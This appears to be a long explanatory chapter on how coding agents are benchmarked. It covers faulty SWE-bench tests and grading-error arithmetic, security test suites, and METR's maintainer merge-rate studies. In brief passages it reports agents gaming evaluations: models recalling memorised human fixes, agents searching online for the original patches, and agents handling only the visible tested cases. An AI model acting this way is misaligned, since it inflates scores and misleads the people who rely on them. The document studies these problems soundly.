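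OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, though it is sometimes mistaken for the error rate of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the total may be higher, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least the kinds of solution that o3 writes.

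OpenAI's second concern was contamination. It found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some human fixes from memory. Over-specific tests make this problem worse because a model that has memorized the human fix can supply details that the tests require but the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1.

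On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Later results strengthen the case for this. A system that scores 97% on the 500 tasks fails only 15, so it passes at least 67 of the 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty. It may have remembered the required details, or guessed them, since some are conventional choices. Either way, the score is hard to interpret as a measure of programming skill.

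Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its system. It also blocks network access and deletes each project's later history so that agents cannot look up the human fix, but a model may still have learned the fix in training.

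Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the whole benchmark for over-specific tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the over-specific cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

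That gap could simply mean the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise the submissions' success rates by up to 12 points. Some of the 61% are probably wrong, because looser tests also let bad patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen the tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed there passed.

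*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard of proof in its audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. If a model suspects that a test is too specific, a coding agent must write a patch that follows the task description but differs from the human fix in the suspect detail. The audit counts an error only if that patch fails the tests. Most repairs add the missing requirement to the description and leave the tests unchanged, which avoids weakening them. The added text may give away the solution, so two models check it for leaks.

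OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it has similar problems. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of its 731 public tasks and report that OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned version. Its audits flagged 200 tasks, and 642 remain after repairs and removals.

### When grading errors change a ranking

Suppose an agent's patches are truly correct on a share s of the tasks. Let a be the false-pass rate, meaning the share of its wrong patches that pass, and b the false-fail rate, the share of its right patches that fail. ("Right" here means functionally correct. METR (2026) found that maintainers would decline to merge many patches that pass the tests.) Right patches contribute s(1 − b) to the observed success rate, and wrong ones contribute (1 − s)a, so

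$$\text{observed rate} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a = a + s(1-a-b)$$

If two models truly solve 60% and 55% of the tasks, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 for both, they score 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 61% and 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.85 = 56.75%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.25. In general, when two models have the same error rates, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. The order stays right as long as a + b is below 1, but a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

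Shared errors also favour weaker models. With these rates, the false passes and false fails cancel out for a model that truly solves two-thirds of the tasks. Models below that level score too high and models above it score too low, with a perfect model scoring 95%.

The order can reverse if the models have different error rates. If the weaker model's false-pass rate is 30%, it scores 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 65.75%, which is higher than the stronger model's 61%. The weaker model would score higher at any false-pass rate above about 19.4%.

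In SWE-ABS, stronger tests lowered the success rate of the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved from second place to first. If the stronger tests are right and there are no false fails, TRAE's patches were wrong on 37.8% of tasks and had wrongly passed on 16.6%. Its false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, was therefore 16.6/37.8, or 44%. Live-SWE-agent's was 12.0/34.6, or 35%. This nine-point difference was enough to hide a three-point difference in true success. Both rates are much higher than the 19.8% SWE-ABS reports because that figure is the share of passing patches that are wrong.

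The tests' error rates can differ between models. A model that has memorized a project's history is more likely to use the function names that the tests call, which lowers its false-fail rate. An agent that works towards visible test results, as in the table-component experiment, may handle only the tested cases, which raises its false-pass rate.

An evaluator who corrects only one kind of error can make the scores less accurate, because the two corrections partly cancel. In SWE-ABS, stronger tests lowered the success rates of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points, while in Aggarwal and Hu's study, looser tests raised those of 30 leading submissions by up to 12 points. It is better to have people regrade a random sample of both passing and failing patches from each agent, and to estimate a and b separately. Benchmarks seldom publish such estimates, though the company Cognition reports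 error rates for the grader of its FrontierCode benchmark.

### A second test suite for security

Functional tests check what the user asked for, which seldom includes security. Suppose the cloth shop requests its "repeat my order" button. The functional tests log in as a customer, press the button and check that the same order goes through. They would pass even if customers could repeat a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address, so catching this fault requires a test that tries it.

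*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built around faults of this kind. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants to a model and barely reviewing the code it writes.

The 186 tasks come from vulnerabilities that programmers introduced into real Python projects and later repaired. The researchers started from more than 20,000 records of such repairs and turned the suitable ones into tasks:

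1. They took the version of the project from just before the repair, which still contained the vulnerability.
2. A coding agent deleted the code for the whole feature that contained it.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, under instructions not to mention security.
4. A third agent compared the request with the repaired version of the feature, line by line. If the repaired code did something that the request gave no reason for, the process started again with a larger deletion.

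Each task has two test suites. The functional suite contains the tests the project had before the repair, averaging 67 per task. The security suite contains the tests the programmers added with the repair, averaging 3.5 per task. The researchers kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional suite and failed the security suite, while the repaired version passed both. Every task therefore includes unsafe human-written code that passed the functional tests.

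Security tests can be over-specific too. The researchers checked all of them by hand and rewrote those that depended on how the original repair worked. This last check reduced the benchmark from 200 tasks to 186.

They tested four models in three harnesses, with one scored attempt per task. In the table, "functional" is the percentage of tasks that passed the functional suite, and "both" (the joint score) is the percentage that passed both suites.

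| Harness and measure | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent: functional | 57.0 | 37.1 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| SWE-agent: both | 11.8 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| OpenHands: functional | 53.2 | 50.5 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| OpenHands: both | 11.8 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Claude Code: functional | 41.4 | 34.9 | 40.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Code: both | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

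Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent had the highest functional score, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure, so 79.3% of the functionally correct ones failed the security tests. In one task, it had to write Django's function for checking passwords. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, while the repaired version performs a dummy check so that the response takes about as long as usual. An attacker who measured the difference in response time could work out which usernames exist.

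The security suite also changes the ranking. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved far fewer tasks functionally than Claude 4 Sonnet (37.1% against 57.0%) but had the higher joint score (12.9% against 11.8%). That lead is only two tasks (24 to 22), so it is safer to treat the models as level. Their conditional scores differ more, with 35% of Gemini's functional solutions secure against 21% of Claude's. But the two models solved different tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the four models only on tasks that all of them had solved functionally, averaging over the harnesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model on function, came first with 30.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet came last with 18.3%.

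In every SusVibes task, a human programmer had already made a security mistake. The benchmark therefore has an unusually high share of tasks where such mistakes are easy to make, so these rates don't apply to ordinary programming.

### Why security prompts can cost functional correctness

The agents in these tests already had a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In the first, called self-selection, the agent chose the relevant risks from a list of the benchmark's weakness types before writing any code. In the second, they told the agent which type of weakness the task involved.

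| Prompt | Functional (%) | Functional and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 |
| Agent selects the risks | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4 | 15.1 |

The loss of seven points came from self-selection. Naming the risk lost only 1.6 points and produced a slightly better joint score. Comparing outcomes task by task, the researchers found that self-selection made some insecure solutions secure but broke others that had been correct and secure. They suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected functional requirements or unusual inputs.

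The agent's choices fit this explanation. It selected an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, although the average task involves only 1.1, and it still often missed the right one. Guarding against irrelevant weaknesses gives the agent more chances to block something the user wanted. However, the researchers did not test this directly, and the joint scores improved by only five or six tasks, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

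Training can improve function and security together. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of planning for security, writing secure code and writing security tests. On AutoBaxBench, where agents build the server side of web applications, the model's functional score rose from 33.7% to 47.7% and its joint score from 18.5% to 32.2%. Further training with hints about each task's vulnerability raised the joint score to 32.9% but lowered the functional score to 46.8%. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to too much attention to security, as in SusVibes, but a change of less than one point could easily be noise.

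### SecureVibeBench and newer models

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 105 tasks from 41 projects in C and C++. Programs in these languages manage memory directly, which makes certain dangerous errors possible. Each task goes back to the change that introduced a vulnerability and gives the agent the same job that the human programmer had. SusVibes starts later, from the version just before the repair, by which time the vulnerability may be years old.

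A solution must first match the human version's behaviour on the project's tests. A program that triggers the original vulnerability must then fail against the solution. Finally, Semgrep, a static analysis tool, scans the code for new risks. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code for 46.7% of tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%.

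Functional and joint scores broadly rose together across the agents, partly because a solution has to work before it can count towards the joint score. The exceptions are therefore more informative. In SWE-agent and OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 both produced correct code for about 40% of tasks, but the joint score was about 9% for Claude and 14% for DeepSeek. Claude Code and Codex had functional scores of 48.6% and 46.7%, at or near the top, but did not lead on the joint score. A team that chose between such agents on function alone could easily pick the less secure one.

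The static scan wrongly fails some solutions because any warning excludes a solution from the joint score. The researchers examined 120 flagged solutions and found that about half were harmless. Since the scan excluded only 4.9% of all solutions, removing the false alarms would raise the average joint score by two or three points. The program that triggers the known vulnerability gives stronger evidence than a scan warning, but it can't detect other vulnerabilities.

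The models tested in both benchmarks date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at passing functional tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but Wang, Peng and colleagues found that it still had a gap between its functional and joint scores on SusVibes. They also used the SusVibes method to build PatchEval-Gen, a benchmark with tasks in three programming languages. Qwen 3.5 35B passed its functional tests on 58.3% of tasks and the security tests as well on 13.3%, almost the same figures as Claude 4 Sonnet's on SusVibes. Agents working on SusVibes often searched online for the original patches, so Wang, Peng and colleagues prohibited it. Scores obtained without such a rule may be too high.

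The same researchers compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure and insecure solutions, all of which passed the functional tests. In the secure ones, the agent had more often planned for the specific risk, written a protection against it and tested that protection. Security correlated most strongly with writing the protection (0.469), and less strongly with planning (0.285) and testing (0.199).

### Is security part of correctness or of quality?

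Kadam's review counts security as quality, with good reason, because the requests in SusVibes include nothing about attackers. Evaluators who fail code for breaking unstated rules seem to repeat the mistake in the Pylint tests, which required a function called get_annotation.

But nearly every request leaves something unstated. The cloth shop's request didn't say that customers may repeat only their own orders, yet the owner would call any other behaviour a bug. Aggarwal and Hu's question about reasonable fixes helps to separate this case from the Pylint one. A competent programmer who hadn't seen the Pylint fix could solve the issue without using that name, and the user would lose nothing. But if the shop's software let customers repeat each other's orders, the shop could not use it. This fault also exists as soon as the code runs, whereas duplicated code causes trouble only if somebody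 changes it later.

Whether a requirement applies can depend on where the code will run. A script that one person uses on their own files may not need protection against malicious input, but the same code on a public website does. The password example is harder to judge than the order example, since many competent programmers would not think of response times. A test for that leak is fair if the project's existing code or documentation shows that its developers care about such leaks, or if the evaluator states the requirement in advance.

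If a test or an attack program shows that someone can misuse the code, the result belongs under correctness, because the code behaves wrongly. A scanner's warning is closer to a sign of quality, because the flagged code may be dangerous only under certain conditions. This was true of 39% of the flagged solutions that Chen, Huang and colleagues examined. Those conditions might never arise, or might appear after a later change.

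Whether security counts as quality or as correctness changes how accurate the functional tests appear. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent solved 57.0% of the SusVibes tasks if security counts as quality, and 11.8% if it counts as correctness. The functional results may contain no errors under the first definition, but under the second, the functional tests passed about half of the agent's wrong solutions (45.2/88.2, or 51%). Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity of "correct" by naming the suites in the result, for example "57.0% passed the functional tests, and 11.8% passed both the functional and the security tests".

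## Asking maintainers whether they would merge the code

Patch A works but repeats its check in three places. The most direct way to find out whether the cloth shop's maintainer would accept it is to ask them, because better tests could not show this.

Records of real pull requests can't replace such a review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 cases and found, like the merge studies described earlier, that outcomes depended on each project's workflow as well as on the agent. A controlled review removes some of those influences and requires a decision and a reason for every patch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review in August 2025 and again in March 2026, the second time with maintainers as the reviewers.

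### Setting up a blind review

The reviewers should be current maintainers of the project, because they know its conventions and apply criteria that other people underrate. *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025) surveyed maintainers and contributors, and both groups named correctness most often as a condition for accepting a pull request (38%), followed by the project's standards (34%) and documentation (31%). But about 13% of maintainers mentioned the rationale for the change, compared with under 4% of contributors.

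The evaluator should conceal who wrote each patch, since reviewers may otherwise judge the author instead of the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers rate the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as the work of a junior author, but labelling it as written with AI made no detectable difference.

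Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why the AI label had so little effect. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, a penalty that came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found that maintainers of real projects merged openly labelled agent pull requests 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones of the same type in the same repository, though the label may not be the cause. Evaluators seldom know reviewers' attitudes in advance, so it is safer to hide both the author's rank and any use of AI.

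Reviewers should also record why they reject a patch, because they often don't in everyday work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-value AI output. The maintainers gave no reason for most of them, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me".

The review form needs to separate complaints that need different remedies, such as bugs, which call for better tests, and copied code, which calls for tidying. It should also cover patches that work but do the wrong job. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database engine Apache DataFusion, reports still seeing a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom instead of the cause. Reviewers should be able to tick several reasons,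 because a patch with a bug may also be badly written.

Finally, the evaluator should mix in patches that people wrote for the same issues and that the project has already merged. If the reviewers reject a third of those, then rejecting a third of an agent's patches is no evidence that the agent does worse than people.

### How much reviewers disagree

Code reviewers often disagreed long before coding agents existed. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions in the study received both positive and negative scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the project still merged the patch 71% of the time on average.

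In one Qt review, the first reviewer gave the highest score and another gave the lowest, arguing that the patch should cover more. They discussed it for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the patch. An evaluator who had recruited only one of these reviewers would have recorded a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which one.

In ordinary review, people can see each other's comments, so their scores are not independent. An evaluator can do better by giving some patches to two maintainers and hiding each one's verdict from the other. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

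$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patches on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two reviewers each accept 40% of patches, they would be expected to agree by chance on 52% of them (0.4² + 0.6²). If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

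Raters agree much less on some judgements about pull requests. In Dautovi and Wu's *VeeReview* (2026), two raters judged whether 25 pull requests contained evidence that someone had checked the changes, and their kappa was only 0.154. In the example above, that kappa would mean the raters agreed on about 59% of patches. The *VeeReview* raters were not deciding whether to merge anything, so maintainers judging their own project may well agree more often, but an evaluator would need to measure their agreement to know.

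### METR's first study, with staff as reviewers

METR's August 2025 study used 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib-js (a large library of JavaScript functions) and Hypothesis (a Python testing tool). Human developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple harness, without seeing the tests from the human pull requests. It passed those tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

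METR then picked one run per task at random, and its own staff reviewed 15 of the patches. They checked each patch for five kinds of problem, counted it as mergeable only if it had none, and found no mergeable patches.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
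| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

(Two of the tasks needed no documentation.)

Patches that passed the tests had most of the other problems about as often as patches that failed. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which computers often store in several parts. Its version passed the tests and worked as well as the human one. But it did its own counting instead of calling a function already in the library, and its tests and documentation were inadequate. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

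The average estimate for the four patches that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers took on average. METR calls these estimates very rough. Still, they suggest that an agent could save a developer time even when none of its patches can be merged without more work.

Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how often working code is mergeable. Even if half of all such patches were mergeable, there would be about a one in 16 chance that none of four chosen at random was. The staff weren't maintainers of the two projects, and they knew that an agent had written the patches. Their rule was also strict, but every patch had at least three of the five problems, so none would have qualified even without the requirement to write tests.

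### METR's second study, with maintainers

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. Together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

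The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, taken from runs that Epoch AI had published. 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years earlier. METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR also removed leftover debugging files from the agents' work, since nobody had asked the agents to clean up.

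Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood before the fix. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. They also rated, from 0 to 100%, how much progress the patch made towards something they could merge. METR organised the reviews in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, to limit the influence of one review on the next. Maintainers were neither harsher nor more lenient in later waves.

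METR used the 31 failing patches to check for false fails. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of the 27 issues these patches covered, so METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Its main result therefore depends on both test results and maintainers' decisions. OpenAI's audit suggests that the true rate of false fails may be higher than one in 27, especially as the 31 patches were not a random sample. If so, the agents' real merge rates would be somewhat higher than the study reports.

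### Adjusting for the rejected human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their own projects had merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

This is why the study has two figures for the gap between tests and maintainers. Before the adjustment, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their merge rates on average. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). If T is the average test score and M the average merge rate, then

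$$T - M = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives an M of about 23% and a T of about 58%. The adjustment raises the merge rate from 23% to 33% and leaves the test score alone. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about 39% (23/58), or 58% after the adjustment. Hence METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

The adjusted gap is the better measure of how agents' patches compare with accepted human work. A manager who wants to know how many patches will pass a first review should use the raw merge rate, because the agent's patches will face the same fussy reviewers as everyone else's.

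The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject patches they should accept but never accept patches they should reject. In the formula for grading errors given earlier, that means a false-fail rate of 32% and a false-pass rate of zero. If the maintainers also accepted 5% of the patches they should have rejected, the true merge rate would be (0.23 − 0.05)/0.63, or about 28%, and the gap would be nearly 30 points. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

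It is also unclear why the maintainers rejected 15 human patches. The maintainers may have been inconsistent, or the projects' standards may have risen since the original merge. Having two maintainers judge the same patch could have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the scikit-learn maintainers split the patches between them. Most of the objections seem to have been minor. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated 85% of them at 80% or more.

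So agents' patches may also have failed over small details. METR checked this by counting a patch as a success if its maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so small details don't explain most of the gap.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest may have standards that agents find harder to meet, or its one reviewer may have been unusually strict. Adding a second pytest maintainer would have been more useful than adding patches for telling these explanations apart.

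### Broken function and poor quality

When a maintainer rejects a passing patch because it doesn't fix the issue or breaks other code, the tests passed it wrongly. Counting these rejections as evidence about code quality would exaggerate how far quality and correctness diverge. Only rejections for style, wordiness or breaches of a project's standards concern quality in the narrow sense.

METR's maintainers gave all of these reasons. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The five models passed the tests on 58% of issues. If 11% to 20% of those passing patches were wrong, as the earlier estimates found for other agents, false passes would account for 6 to 12 points of the raw 34.9-point gap. Most of the gap would then come from other causes,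 chiefly code quality and reviewers' inconsistency. This is a rough estimate, because the error rate may differ for these models and maintainers reading a patch may notice different bugs from the ones that generated tests expose.

The results may also undercount quality problems, because the review form recorded only one main reason per rejection. A patch that was both broken and badly written may count only as broken.

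It is debatable how far the remaining rejections reflect quality rather than taste. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), says that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". Human patches were subject to the same opinions and did better, which partly answers this objection. But a maintainer may dislike the typical style of AI code, such as long comments, without finding the code harder to maintain. Blinding can't prevent this, since the style itself may reveal the author. METR acknowledges that maintainers could have guessed where patches came from, and might even have recognised human patches from their project's history.

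A maintainer's taste matters in practice because the maintainer decides what gets merged. But one project's judgments can mislead when they are used to measure how hard the code will be to change.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4

GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The study also gives each model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. The table gives this figure twice, with success defined first by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions.

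| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the tests, but judged by the maintainers' decisions it is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed the tests half as often. The horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the shortest horizons involve extrapolation. The difference between horizons of two and four minutes is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the maintainers' reasons for rejection.

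Unlike in most comparisons between published scores, all five models attempted the same issues, in runs from the same source, and the same maintainers judged the results without knowing which model had written what. But the comparison covers only one OpenAI model in one harness, and nobody had told the models to match each project's style, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models in general write worse code, or that GPT-5 would have done so with different instructions.

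The three later Claude models also show why test scores can improve without a similar improvement in merge rates, and vice versa. Claude Opus 4 produced nine more passing patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more, because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only three more passing patches than Claude Opus 4, but it improved mostly in code quality, so a maintainer would have noticed this upgrade more than the previous one.

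### Is the gap growing?

The adjusted gap between test scores and merge rates grew by 9.6 percentage points a year across the five models, with a standard error of 5.5. This increase is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and METR calls the evidence weak.

It also depends heavily on GPT-5, a late model with a high test score and a low merge rate. When METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark on release, which excludes GPT-5, the estimated growth fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). With that much uncertainty, the gap could be shrinking quickly. In the scikit-learn results alone, the gap shrank by 12.1 points a year (standard error 10.0).

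The gap could grow even if the quality of working code stayed the same. Suppose maintainers had accepted 58% (adjusted) of every model's passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the issues, so its gap would have been 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 66%, so its gap would have been 28 points. The two models came out about 15 months apart, so the gap would have grown by more than 11 points a year, slightly more than the growth METR measured.

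Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that merge rates had not improved at all since early 2025. It compares three ways of predicting each model's merge rate from the other four: a rising line, a single step upwards and a constant. The constant had the smallest squared error (0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line). But five uncertain merge rates are too few to establish either steady progress or its absence, because with so few points a simple fit often predicts best even when a real trend exists. GPT-5's low merge rate near the end of the period also flattens the line.

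### One attempt, old issues and older models

Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments. Human developers usually revise a pull request after review, and the human patches were the final versions that projects had merged. The merge rates therefore describe an agent's first submission, and a team that sends comments back to the agent should get more usable patches. METR doesn't claim that the models can't satisfy maintainers, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The guide to project norms from He and colleagues produced no clear gain in joint success, which is some reason to doubt this. Comments on a specific patch may help more than general guidance, but METR's study can't show how much.

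Other conditions made it easier or harder for patches to pass review, and their effects partly cancel out. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so they may have missed faults that those checks would have caught. They were also told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the earlier study had too few tests. The issues were old, so the maintainers may have remembered the human fixes or applied newer standards. These conditions also applied to the human patches, but the adjustment can correct only for effects that were equally strong on both kinds of patch.

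The tasks in the March sample were also small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. That difference alone could explain why some AI-written patches were acceptable in March and none in August, so the two results don't show improvement over time.

Paid reviewers may also be more patient than maintainers now are in practice. Lamb reports that DataFusion's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and that he could no longer give each one as much attention as before. Projects had also chosen to fix every issue in METR's study, whereas maintainers normally receive some patches for problems that nobody has.

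The age of the models is the most serious limitation for anyone choosing an agent today. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Miguel de Icaza, maintainer of the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of patches that people chose to submit, but it suggests that current merge rates could be considerably higher.

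Joel Becker, one of the researchers on the March study, expects the gap to matter less with time. According to The Decoder, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would soon disappear. At that rate, closing it would take 10 to 20 months. But the argument works only if agents improve as quickly at satisfying maintainers as they do at passing tests, and we can't tell from the five models in the study whether they do.

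As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, listed no repeat of the study with newer models. Each repeat would take many more hours of maintainers' time. FrontierCode, the benchmark described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, reduces that time by having maintainers write down their criteria for a grader to apply.

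## Turning a maintainer's standards into an automatic grader

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026 to automate the kind of judgement that METR's maintainers had made by hand. Maintainers write down in advance what they would look for in a patch, and a program then grades every model's work against those criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) as evidence that models can score well on older benchmarks with patches that maintainers would reject.

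### From a review to a rubric

More than 20 developers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version, drawing on maintainers' knowledge of 36 open-source projects. Some tasks combine several related pull requests and others start from a free-form request, whereas each SWE-bench task comes from a single pull request. Each task took over 40 hours, for a total of more than 6,000 hours, so the method makes sense only if the tasks are used to test many models.

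The agent receives a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's general rules for testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would. The maintainer also writes a rubric, a list of criteria that the agent doesn't see. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Blockers include correct behaviour and sometimes speed or limits on what the patch may change. The other criteria, such as readability, affect the score but wouldn't normally stop a merge.

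A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker. Otherwise it passes, and its score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. In version 2.0, a passing patch scores between 70% and 100%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

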